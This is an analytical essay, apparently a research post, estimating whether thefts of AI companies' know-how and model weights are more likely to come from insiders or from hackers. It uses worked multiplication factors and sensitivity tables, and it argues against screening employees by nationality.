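The number of staff with access matters most for weights, because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, whereas research ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. With fewer potential insiders, hacking should account for a larger share of weight thefts. But the effect is limited, because hackers often use stolen staff accounts, and restricting access also leaves them fewer accounts to steal. The number of employees who can copy the weights at each company is not public, so the size of this effect is a guess.

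Pay and job mobility favour theft by insiders, at least of know-how. Many earlier thieves copied files shortly before changing jobs, and Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) linked rapid hiring at AI companies to a growing risk of theft. High salaries make employees more expensive to bribe, but probably not too expensive for a state. RAND puts the budget of a standard operation by a leading state service at up to $10 million, nearly six times the value of Sinovel's contract with the AMSC employee. Mobility also makes some theft unnecessary. Baidu, for example, opened its first Silicon Valley office in 2011 to draw on local expertise.

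Internal monitoring gives spies a reason to prefer hacking to using insiders, because an insider who gets caught can go to prison, while a hacker in China usually just loses access. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, and the FBI arrested Alfozan nine days later. According to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are also recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. RAND likewise assumes in its security levels that stopping a lone insider takes weaker defences than stopping a leading state service. But monitoring can fail, as Google's did with Ding.

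Beijing's interest in AI should increase both hacking and the use of insiders, but it is unclear which would grow more. Proofpoint's report on hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee is one sign of that interest, and an alleged case of human spying is another. Tatlow's *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* reports that US intelligence officials have concluded that Alice Huang, who once ran a Singapore company called Megaspeed, was a Ministry of State Security asset with a personal connection to Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia says no secrets were compromised, and Beijing calls the allegations smears.

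*AI Integrity* (2026) rates states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. But it covers secret tampering with models rather than theft, and it acknowledges that the two groups overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits a company's staff.

### A worked example

The earlier estimate for thefts of company technology was between 0.28 and 1.67 intrusions for every insider theft. We can multiply that ratio by a factor for each difference between the historical cases and AI companies, using a factor above 1 if the difference favours intrusion and below 1 if it favours insiders. These factors are judgements rather than measurements.

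| Difference | Know-how | Weights | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 1 | 2 | Few staff can copy weights, but hackers also have fewer accounts to steal |
| Pay and job mobility | 0.5 | 1 | Job moves double insider thefts of know-how |
| Internal monitoring | 1.5 | 1.5 | Insiders risk arrest |
| Beijing's priority | 1 | 1 | Both methods increase |
| Attackers' use of AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | Attacks double, but thefts rise by less |
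| All five multiplied | 1.125 | 4.5 | |

For know-how, the adjustments almost cancel out. At the low end, 0.28 becomes 0.31 intrusions per insider theft, or 24% of the total, and at the high end intrusions make up 65%. For weights, they lead across the whole range, with 56% to 88%. Both results depend on a few assumptions:

| Target | Changed assumption | Intrusion share |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | None | 24–65% |
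| Know-how | Job moves quadruple insider thefts | 14–48% |
| Know-how | AI makes intrusions five times as common | 51–86% |
| Weights | None | 56–88% |
| Weights | Staff access makes no difference | 38–79% |
| Weights | Isolated servers make intrusions eight times rarer | 14–48% |

The assumption about isolated servers matters most for weights. If AI companies protect their servers about as well as earlier victims did, the historical record and the adjustments are both consistent with hackers stealing more than insiders. If they isolate the weights as AMSC isolated its code, insiders could steal more. For know-how, which group steals more depends on how much AI helps hackers.

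The calculation starts from the same range for both targets because nobody has published separate figures. It also treats the adjustments as independent, although a government that gives AI a higher priority may also give its hackers better AI.

### Paint makers and AI laboratories

One objection is that these calculations should not start from thefts from manufacturers and paint makers. Valspar's technical director copied paint formulas in an industry that interested few spies, whereas the leading AI companies are few and closely watched by their own security teams and the FBI. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's quick work and public announcement as a sign of how high the stakes are. If the FBI pursues insiders at AI companies harder than it did at paint makers, new cases will also overstate the insider share.

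But important companies can still have weak security. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) quoted a description of the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and pointed to a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Security may have improved since then, but the OpenAI conference room had no camera when someone planted the recorder. The older cases also include Boeing and GE, which had serious security, and Ding still got documents out of Google, which had far more resources than a paint maker.

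The old cases are useful for showing how employees steal, but much less useful for predicting how thefts from AI companies will divide between insiders and hacking. There are so few laboratories that a single theft could shift the percentages substantially. A country that wanted a particular model would need to steal its weights only once, so even if hacking did account for 80% of thefts, that would be a poor reason to ignore insiders.

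### Why nationality is a poor screen

Concern about insiders can easily become suspicion of Chinese employees. CSIS concluded that "while nationality is a predictive factor for espionage, ethnicity is not". It reasoned that Chinese nationals often plan to return home or have close family in China, which exposes them to pressure, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited.

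CSIS does not publish a rate for either group, though. Its 41% figure for private Chinese citizens is their share of known cases, not the chance that any one person will spy. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 200 of them Chinese nationals, and each of the 200 is five times as likely to steal as each of the other 1,800. The 1,800 would still commit 64% of the thefts, and almost all of the 200 would be innocent. A company that watched only Chinese nationals would also have missed the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI.

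Prosecutors' record is another reason for caution. In Kim's data, serious charges failed more than twice as often against defendants with Asian names as against those with Western names. CSIS says ethnicity does not predict spying at all. Unusual copying and undeclared second jobs are better warning signs, and Ding's case involved both.
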